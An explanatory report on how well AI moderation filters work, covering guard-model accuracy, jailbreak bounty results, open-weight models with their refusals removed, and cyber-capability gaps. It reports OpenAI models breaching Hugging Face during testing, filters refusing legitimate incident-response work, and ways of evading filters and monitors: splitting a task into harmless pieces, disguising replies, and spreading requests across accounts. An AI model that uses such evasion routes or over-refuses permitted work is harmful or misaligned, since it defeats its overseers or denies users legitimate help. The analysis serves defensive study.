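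Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content, so these results cover only clear cases. The results also depend on what each system counts as harmful. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which the strict setting counts as harmful. When the researchers counted it as safe, detection of harmful inputs fell to 82.3%.

A filter's catch rate can vary widely by subject, which an average doesn't show. OpenAI's endpoint caught 95% of prompts about physical harm but only 46% of those about invading someone's privacy. Its 13 categories don't include privacy, so some of these misses reflect a difference in policy. A developer who needs privacy protection would have to get it elsewhere.

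A moderation model's measured accuracy also varies with the language and prompts used to test it. In Meta's own test, reported in the model card on Hugging Face, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful replies in English and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. It caught 43% on average in seven other languages. Mozilla.ai tested the older Llama Guard 3 on two collections of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 2.8% of the prompts in one collection and 12.6% in the other.

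Machlovi and colleagues tested GGuard and several competitors on GuardEval, a benchmark they assembled from 13 existing datasets. They reported an F1 score, which combines recall, the share of harmful items that a filter catches, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers calculated F1 separately for the safe and unsafe classes and averaged the two. In their main result for prompts, GGuard scored 0.832, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's endpoint and 0.61 for Llama Guard 3. But they had built GGuard and trained it on another part of GuardEval, so it had learned from the same sources and labels as the test. On five outside datasets, its lead over OpenAI's endpoint was much smaller, at 0.782 to 0.703. The other models were also old versions, including a September 2024 release of OpenAI's moderation model.

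Machlovi and colleagues' detailed results are less favourable to GGuard than the headline. Its average F1 was 0.776 on prompts and 0.729 on replies, and it caught only 46.2% of unsafe replies. Some of the benchmark's labels are also debatable. A request for a plan to reconstruct the Taj Mahal is labelled unsafe, and a request for Jeff Bezos's home address is labelled safe. A filter can therefore score low on GuardEval because its results differ from debatable labels, as well as because it misses real harm.

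### Why most flags can be wrong

Harmful items make up most of the BELLS-O input test but are likely to be a small share of the requests an ordinary service receives. A larger share of flags would therefore probably be false alarms in the service than in the test.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of harmful requests and has a 1% false positive rate. It flags 900 harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

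In general, if a share p of requests is harmful,

precision = (p × recall) / [p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate]

If half of the requests were harmful, the same filter would have 99% precision and an F1 score of 0.94 for harmful requests, but with one harmful request in 1,000, its F1 is 0.15. A filter can therefore score very well on a balanced benchmark even if most of the requests it flags in actual use are harmless.

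The 0.0% false positive rates in BELLS-O come from only 300 harmless prompts, so they are statistically compatible with true rates as high as 1.3%. At that rate, Qwen3Guard would wrongly flag about 13,000 of the 999,000 harmless requests, and only 7% of its flags would be correct. Showing that a filter is accurate enough for a large service takes a far larger sample of harmless requests.

A filter whose flags are 8% correct is still useful, because a flagged request is about 80 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. Reviewing all 10,890 flagged requests by hand, at a minute each, would take one person about 23 eight-hour days. A second automatic check would cost less. If it kept 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, 855 harmful and about 500 harmless requests would remain, and 63% of the remaining flags would be correct.

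OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers flag content that might need review, and a slower reasoning model examines it. The classifiers have to catch as much of this content as possible, because the reasoning model examines only what they flag. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing for this kind of safety reasoning.

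The operator can also wait for repeated flags before acting. With a 1% false positive rate, a harmless user who sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one flag, but only about a one in 300 chance of getting five or more. These figures assume that false flags are random, which they often aren't. A nurse who regularly asks about overdoses could be flagged many times. Machlovi and colleagues found that GGuard's false positive rate was 45 to 49 percentage points higher for content involving Black or Muslim identities than for content involving nonbinary gender, the study's baseline. Closing accounts after repeated flags could therefore penalise particular groups.

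The best filter also depends on how rare harm is and how much each kind of mistake costs. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, expresses this as

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

R is the average loss per request, π is the share of requests that are harmful, FA is the false positive rate, and Miss is the share of harmful requests the filter misses. λ is how heavily a miss is weighted relative to a false alarm. In Hu's tests, Llama Guard 3 had a false positive rate of 4.8% and missed 34.5% of harmful items, while another guard model, WildGuard, had a false positive rate of 13.1% and missed 10.9%.

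If half of all requests are harmful, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, WildGuard is better because it misclassifies 12% of requests, against 20% for Llama Guard 3. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, Llama Guard 3 is better, at 5% against 13%. At that rate, WildGuard is better only if a miss is at least 350 times as bad as a false alarm. That weighting could be reasonable for requests for help with a biological weapon, but probably not for insults.

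Hu also tested six ordinary language models as moderators. All were overconfident, but their confidence still helped show which decisions needed checking. Gemma 2 9B made mistakes on 17.3% of items overall, but on only 8.4% of the half it was most confident about. An operator could let the model decide that half and send the rest to human reviewers.

### What two layers stop together

When a filter checks a model's replies, a harmful request succeeds only if both layers fail:

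P(harm passes) = P(model complies) × P(filter misses, given that the model complied)

If the model complies with 10% of harmful requests and the filter misses 10% of those, 1% of all harmful requests get through. If the filter instead misses half of the requests the model complies with, 5% get through.

The second case is possible even for a filter that misses only 10% of harmful content overall. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful requests, 900 are blunt and 100 are subtly worded. The model refuses all the blunt requests but answers all the subtle ones, so it fails on 10% of the total. The filter misses 50 exchanges of each kind, so its overall miss rate is also 10%. Since it catches only half of the subtle exchanges, 50 harmful answers get through, which is 5% of all requests. Multiplying the two overall rates would give only 1%.

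To measure the conditional miss rate, an operator would have to collect harmful requests that its own model answers and run the filter on those replies, because a benchmark that tests the filter alone can't supply that rate. A filter may share weaknesses with the model it protects if the two have a common origin. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by fine-tuning gpt-oss, and Meta derived Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout. Users can raise the miss rate further by looking for wording that defeats both layers.

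The same example shows what happens if someone removes the model's refusals. The model now answers all 1,000 requests, and the filter's overall miss rate applies to them:

| | Harmful replies without a filter | Harmful replies with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal intact | 100 | 50 |
| Refusal removed | 1,000 | 100 |

The filter stops 50 harmful replies when the model's refusal is intact and 900 when it is removed. Removing refusal doubles the number that get through, from 50 to 100. Without the filter, that number would rise tenfold, from 100 to 1,000.

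A filter can work as a second layer because it has its own weights or runs on another company's servers, so fine-tuning the main model doesn't change it. Waibl and colleagues designed their output test for this situation, using an uncensored model to write the replies. The filters in the accuracy table caught 70% to 96% of the harmful replies. But ShieldGemma 2B, a small guard model from Google, caught only 18%, so an operator can't assume that every filter will work. The test was also limited, because the harmful requests were direct and the researchers had checked only a fifth of the harmful replies by hand.

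A filter helps only while the operator keeps it running. Someone who removed a model's refusals on purpose is unlikely to run a filter on their own machine, but a company that weakened the refusals by accident might. For example, fine-tuning Llama 2 on dialogue summaries raised its rate of harmful answers to 23.4%. A filter that missed 10% of those answers would cut the rate to 2.3%.

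## How well does moderation hold up against determined users?

The catch rates in BELLS-O come from direct requests, but a determined user who is blocked will reword the request and try again. The strongest evidence that extra layers can slow such a user comes from UK AISI, which tested two leading systems released six months apart and found that the second took 40 times as much expert effort to break. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. The first system took 10 minutes because a publicly known vulnerability worked on it. The second took more than seven hours because the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

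The institute links this kind of progress to safeguards that several companies have added, including new safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for universal jailbreaks. The comparison can't show how much the filters contributed, because the two systems may have differed in all of these ways. It also measures only the effort needed to find an attack. Once found, the second jailbreak worked about as well as the first.

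### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic's researchers came closer to isolating the effect of the filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). They started from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content a filter should allow or block. Its rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow requests to explain high-school chemistry but block requests for help purifying restricted chemicals. A language model with no safety training wrote harmful and harmless examples to match the rules. The researchers then translated and reworded the examples, used known jailbreak techniques to disguise some of them, and trained two filters on the results.

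One filter checks the user's input, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it, so the user doesn't have to wait for a check on the complete text. After each token, the second filter estimates whether the whole reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. No report showed it answering more than five in full detail.

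One report that had seemed completely successful exploited a mistake in how Anthropic had installed the output filter. The mistake let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged a reply. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have sold it in that form.

To compare the layers, Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the attackers' prompts against several versions of the system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Safety training reduced this to 14%, adding the input filter reduced it to 2%, and adding both filters reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters. Even so, the results are direct evidence that the filters, not the model's own refusals, stopped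 most of the attacks that could have worked.

A second version, designed to block help with chemical weapons, was much more practical. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. Refusals of ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. The test included types of jailbreak that were not in the filters' training data. But nobody adapted the jailbreaks to this version after each failure, so the result is weaker evidence about determined users than the work on the prototype.

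### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material so that the input filter missed it. They could also get the model to disguise its reply so that the output filter could not interpret it without seeing the request. Such disguises tend to make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a set of difficult science questions, but 49% under one attack of this kind and 32% under another. The gap between those two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

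The researchers responded with a filter that checks each reply together with the request that led to it. Attackers then found serious jailbreaks about half as often, but the filter cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair. To reduce the cost, the researchers screened traffic in two stages, as OpenAI does, running a cheap check before a larger filter.

In the final system, the first check looks for signs of harm in the main model's internal activations. This takes little extra computation because the model has to produce those activations anyway. The check passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model, and the system combines the two scores. The two checks tended to make different mistakes. Their scores on attempted jailbreaks were less closely related than those of two separate language models.

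In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer at least six of eight weapons questions with half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, relative to the 2025 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, tested again | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
| Request and reply checked together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
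| Two-stage filter | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Cunningham and colleagues' system clearly needs much less compute, but it reduces refusals by less than it first appears. They compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the earlier study, yet the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of traffic when they tested it again.

The gain in robustness is also uncertain, because the final system's rate is based on a single serious jailbreak. If that system were as weak as the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The rewards and questions also changed during the programme, so the rows are not perfectly comparable.

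Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. The paid attackers had also failed to find one that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort. More skilled attackers may therefore still break a filter that withstood a bounty programme.

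### Where filters still fail

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and automation may reduce the effort needed to find them. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do much of this work, the hours of expert labour needed to break a system will be a less useful measure of its security.

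Defenders can also automate the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 processor-hours, or about 80 years on a single processor, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It planned to continue the search after release and to reproduce, fix and retest any jailbreaks that people reported.

Researchers at Amazon used a jailbreak to get Anthropic's Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide code that exploited one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that their findings prompted a US government directive, which led Anthropic to disable the model for every user. Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any abilities unique to its most capable models, and it brought Fable 5 back with an improved filter.

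Anthropic has since proposed a scale for grading such failures in cybersecurity. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers more than their existing tools do, works on more kinds of task, takes less effort to turn into an attack, or is easier for others to discover. If it only helps someone find a flaw that every security scanner already detects, it scores zero. This is a sensible way to separate trivial jailbreaks from dangerous ones, although a company grading its own failures has an incentive to score them low.

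Protection also varies by subject. UK AISI notes that a company may build a monitoring model for one kind of misuse but leave its system much easier to misuse in other ways. In some cases, the systems it tested answered malicious requests without any jailbreak. Results can vary even within a well-defended subject. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, four reports contained answers to the most resistant question that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, compared with more than 30 reports for the least resistant question.

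A filter can also be too weak for the model it guards. If a user and a capable model communicate in a language or code that the filter can't interpret, the filter will miss harmful content. UK AISI warns that this could make a more capable system easier to attack. Sharma and colleagues found that robustness rose steadily with size across five sizes of classifier, but larger filters cost more. A cheaper remedy may be to check the main model's activations, because the model must interpret a disguised request before it can answer.

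A filter can delay misuse even if someone will eventually break it. UK AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. It ends when people can get the same ability from a model without the filter. Since open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on cybersecurity tasks, even a perfect filter on the best closed model might not delay cybersecurity misuse for long.

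### Harmful work in harmless pieces

A filter that judges each request separately can miss harm that is spread over many requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, which are ordinary requests with nothing in them for a filter to block.

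To measure how much this tactic helps, the researchers needed questions that a well-guarded model would refuse and a weak model couldn't answer. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 biology questions. A small open-weight model that complied with harmful requests divided each question into innocent-looking parts. It sent the parts to a stronger, guarded model and combined the replies into an answer.

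GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly and at most 18.7% under any of four kinds of jailbreak. It answered 50.6% when the requests were split. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 3% when asked directly to 46% with split requests, about the same as under the most effective jailbreak. Splitting helped less against models that refused less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65% of the questions when asked directly and 82% when the requests were split, but up to 89% under a jailbreak.

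The test has only 50 multiple-choice questions, and answering them is much easier than planning or carrying out an attack. Still, the small model alone did little better than guessing, so most of the improvement must have come from the guarded model's replies. The result also shows how open-weight models can weaken the protection around closed ones. The attacker does the openly harmful part of the work on a private machine, and the closed model's provider receives only harmless-looking questions.

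Brown and colleagues then tested whether Llama Guard 3 could detect these questions. They measured the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen harmful request as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split requests. After the researchers trained it on examples of the same attacks, the scores rose to 0.89 and 0.76.

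### Monitoring across a user's requests

Since the evidence is spread over many requests, a provider can look for it in the user's whole history. The simplest method is to check the most recent requests together, but a user can defeat this by asking many harmless questions in between. Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old they were, and had a language model judge them as a group.

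Suppose a user sends 400 requests, and 20 of them, spread evenly, are part of a harmful project. The latest 100 requests would contain about five of those. A list of the 30 most suspicious requests could contain all 20 if the filter had ranked each one at least slightly more suspicious than most of the other requests.

This method raised the detection score from 0.71 to 0.86 when Llama 3 70B made the judgement, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the much smaller Llama Guard. Recognising a pattern across requests seems to take a more capable model than judging them one at a time.

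Users who mixed in enough harmless requests could still cause many more false alarms, which is a serious problem if malicious users are rare. The method also works only if the provider can trace the requests to one person, so an attacker could avoid it by splitting the work across several accounts. Splitting it across several companies' models should also avoid detection, unless the companies share their records.

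OpenAI uses a version of this approach for its Astra model, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It monitors a wider context for users it considers high-risk, which helps it catch misuse spread across conversations. The model also refuses more kinds of cybersecurity requests from them. Most customers avoid the strictest rules, but users wrongly classed as high-risk will have more legitimate requests refused.

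### The cost of blocking legitimate work

Over-blocking can hinder legitimate security work. When Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, commercial models' safeguards blocked the company's own investigators. The models were Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The intruder had left a log of more than 17,000 events, and analysing it meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. After switching to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, Hugging Face finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

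The attacker was a group of OpenAI's own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability. It later said that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the attack, which implies that they were not fully active during the test. The investigators therefore faced filters that had not restrained the attacker.

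Under Anthropic's rules, incident response, log analysis and malware analysis are benign uses that Fable 5's filters are not meant to block. By that standard, blocking Hugging Face's investigation was a mistake, but a predictable one, because Anthropic sets its filters to stop some requests that are probably harmless so that they are less likely to miss a harmful one. It calls this a "safety margin", and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. When Anthropic released the model again on June 30, it warned that the filters would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

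A low average refusal rate can hide how much moderation affects people who work on sensitive subjects. If a service refuses 0.05% of a million requests, it refuses 500. Most customers will never notice, but those refusals are likely to be concentrated among people who work on such subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters increased refusals more for chemistry questions than for general traffic. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the check on internal activations, which takes little compute, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate filters did.

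Refusals disrupt some security work far more. In a test reported in Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), the standard version of GPT-5.6 completed only 1.5% of a set of requests from security researchers. The figure covers only the requests in that test, not everything such researchers ask, but the standard model was almost useless for that kind of work.

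Over-blocking can also undermine safety if it drives people to models without filters. Hugging Face says that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but it advises other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. A company that follows this advice will do some of its most sensitive work where no provider can monitor it. That is probably harmless for a security team, but anyone else can run the same model.

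### Access for verified professionals

Providers can reduce this drawback by relaxing the filters for people whose identity and work they have checked. A request to develop an attack on a piece of software may come from a criminal or from someone the owner has hired to test it, and the wording often won't show which. Anthropic says it expects to block the riskiest tasks of this kind on Fable 5 until it can better limit them to people it knows to be legitimate. It also says it offers direct access to a more capable model, Mythos 5.1, only to vetted individuals and organisations.

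OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of security researchers' requests in a test where the standard version completed 1.5%. OpenAI's researchers also used it to find two previously unknown flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and Google then fixed them. For Astra, OpenAI planned to give advanced cybersecurity access to a small group of testers first, then expand it through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

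Verification should also make monitoring more reliable, because a user who has to prove their identity will find it harder to spread harmful work over several accounts. But a criminal could steal a verified account, or an approved user could misuse their own, so the provider would still need to monitor verified accounts even after relaxing their filters.

The provider also decides who qualifies for special access. Hanna Foerster, a computer science researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some companies offer it for research on defence, but that academics who study offensive abilities find it much harder to get. Foerster points to open models as another option for them.

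Approval may also come too late in an emergency. Hugging Face would have needed it before the break-in to avoid losing time. Even with approval, it would have had to send the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, to an outside company.

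## Who can moderate a model that anyone can download?

The provider of a closed model chooses filters that apply to every customer. When a developer publishes a model's weights, each operator decides which filters to use. The developer can include a good filter in the release, but it protects people only if the operator uses it, and the operators most likely to cause harm are also the most likely to leave it out.

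### Three operators and their reasons to filter

A company that runs a customer chatbot usually wants a filter, because harmful replies can drive away customers or lead to lawsuits. Suppose its chatbot receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful requests, and the model answers 100 of those. A filter blocks 90 of those answers. If running the filter costs $250 and wrongly blocked messages cost another $200 in lost business, the company pays $5 for each harmful reply it prevents. The filter is worth the money if such a reply costs the company more than $5 on average.

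This operator is more likely to neglect moderation than to avoid it deliberately. It may not realise that fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, or know which model its supplier uses. A filter that comes with the weights and runs by default helps this operator most.

A commercial host with many customers has less reason to filter, because much of the cost of a harmful reply falls on the customer whose product displayed it or on a third party. If the host bears only a tenth of that cost, the same filter pays for itself only when a harmful reply does more than $50 of damage in total. Strict filtering could also drive security researchers and other legitimate customers to a rival.

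Companies that host models still reserve the right to act against abuse, but only on their own servers. AWS's terms allow automated abuse detection on the models it runs. Mistral, a French company that publishes weights and also sells access to its models, may automatically monitor the use of its products, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms.

A filter would only hinder someone who runs a model privately to cause harm, because they want the harmful reply.

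The hardware is a smaller obstacle than the size of Kimi K3 suggests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3. If its weights were compressed as much as OpenAI compressed those of gpt-oss-120b, they would fit on three 80-gigabyte processors, which a small criminal group could rent.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private use of this kind matters more than access to a restricted closed model. Saxe expects criminals to manage teams of hacking agents that break into networks and spread through them with little supervision. Anthropic has already documented similar operations by people using its models. It could do so because their requests passed through its servers, which would not happen with a model running on a criminal's own machine.

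### What model-sharing sites can see and remove

A host that runs a model can see what people ask it. A model-sharing site mainly stores files, so its operators can see who uploads a model but not how people use it after downloading. Hugging Face, the largest such site, therefore has to judge a model by its files and description.

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in Transformer. Such models are easy to find, but the count does not measure how dangerous they are. Uploaders choose their own tags, the same model can appear in several versions, and a small, old model without refusals may be of little use to a criminal.

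Hugging Face's rules prohibit "content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to the text archived in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Whether the first prohibition covers a model without refusals depends largely on how "designed" is interpreted. Such a model will help with an attack if someone asks, but it will also answer a novelist or a security researcher, and its uploader may have had no particular use in mind.

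In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Other models from the same uploader remained, including another GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, which users could download after accepting conditions. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others. If it based the decision on the name, an uploader could avoid removal by choosing a less explicit name.

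A separate clause sets a stricter standard for two other harms. Before uploading anything, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which links the clause to users in Australia. The standard covers what a model could do, regardless of its purpose. If it also applied to cyberattacks, it would probably rule out most capable models without refusals, and many ordinary ones, because any model that writes good code can help write malicious code.

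GitHub, which hosts software code, has a different rule for security tools that both attackers and defenders use. It steps in when someone is using the site itself to deliver malware or attacks, usually by putting the content behind a login, temporarily if possible. That works for code because GitHub can see some of the abuse on its own service. Misuse of a downloaded model happens on other people's computers, so a model-hosting site that waited for evidence of abuse would rarely get any.

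Testing every upload would be a huge task. Toh and Jain point out that public repositories hold millions of models, many of them derived from a small number of originals, and that a safety evaluation of the original is weak evidence about an altered version. Casper and colleagues call for better ways to trace where a model came from. A site could use these methods to identify models derived from the few originals capable enough to worry about, and test those first.

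Removing a model from one site may also just move it to another. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, announced that it would ban models of real people. Its users organised to save the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had given uploaders notice before the deletions, which made this easier. Without notice, users might save fewer copies, but a single copy is enough to upload a model again.

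Even so, having to remove safeguards can put off people with little skill or patience. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards, but that distributing such models to everyone creates obvious risks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, replies that removing them merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, who led the research on the refusal direction, feels "a bit torn". Hugging Face's experience supports part of Weidmann's case, since refusals by closed models obstructed its investigation of a break-in.

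Commercial interests may also influence what Hugging Face allows. Nvidia, which is buying the company, sells the processors that people use to run models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models.

### What a licence can forbid

A developer can forbid harmful uses in the licence that comes with the weights. This may influence a company that has lawyers and a reputation to protect, and it gives a host a reason to drop a customer who violates the licence. But the developer can enforce the licence only against someone it can identify and take to court. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence explicitly prohibited it.

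Some developers don't try to moderate models that anyone can download. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute the model for almost any purpose. Z.ai therefore has no grounds under the licence to object to a version with its refusals removed.

### How an open model weakens a closed model's filter

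A filter on a closed model deters people only if they can't easily get the same help elsewhere. For a task that both kinds of model can do, the obstacle an attacker faces is

cost of misuse = the lower of (cost of getting past the closed model's filter) and (cost of setting up an open model)

A closed model's filter matters most for abilities that only closed models have. FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost at least $14,000. If an attacker could set up an equally useful open-weight model for $500, misuse would cost $500, and doubling the strength of the closed model's filter wouldn't change that. If no open-weight model could do the task, the attacker would have to pay the full $14,000.

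GLM-5.3 shows how quickly those abilities can spread. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. It gave access only to trusted defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this work. Blanco (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks on known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance.

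Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques, none of which worked on the Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and gains if customers think its rival unsafe. But other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security research firm Irregular had never recorded a stronger performance from an openly available model. Still, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks, even when a single success counted as completion.

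There is less evidence of actual harm. Blanco recounts that on October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert considers this a reason not to ban open models. It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker ran in private. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 against treating a lack of catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety.

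### Four to seven months

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models on cybersecurity. It gets this figure by finding the closed model that did about as well as a given open-weight model, then counting the months between their releases.

UK AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking encryption, with five attempts at each task. A technically minded novice could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight would take an expert with at least ten years' experience. The institute also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack by themselves on simulated networks. It published detailed results for one of these, the 32-step corporate network it later used for Kimi K3, with ten runs per model. CAISI's own comparison of GLM-5.2 with closed models produced similar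 results.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, corporate network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI, corporate network | None; did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
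| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

The institute bases its headline figure on GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested, which is sensible for estimating risk because an attacker can pick the best model available. It considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because they come from fewer tests. It can't tell whether a model that stalls partway through an attack lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. The headline figure probably overstates the gap slightly, because the testers didn't try to get the most out of the open-weight models.

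Open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could try DeepSeek's model about 70 times, which might make up for some of its weakness. Someone using their own hardware would have different costs.

The size of the gap depends on the model and the test. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in British and American government testing, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Three weeks later, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, which put it ahead of Fable 5 (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3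 specifically to find vulnerabilities.

UK AISI warned in July that its estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to doing so on browser attacks within five months. The best closed models have since improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model could match them by about the middle of 2027.

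### Using the adaptation buffer

The lag limits the length of the adaptation buffer, the time defenders have to prepare. Anthropic tried to use that time by restricting the release of Mythos Preview. In the four to five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, trusted defenders began searching critical software for flaws. They found more than 10,000, according to Fasano and colleagues.

After defenders find a flaw, someone has to write a correction and users have to install it. If those two steps took three months and the buffer lasted four and a half months, defenders would have to find the flaw in the first six weeks to fix it in time. Organisations that update their systems slowly, such as many hospitals, would benefit less from the buffer than large technology companies.

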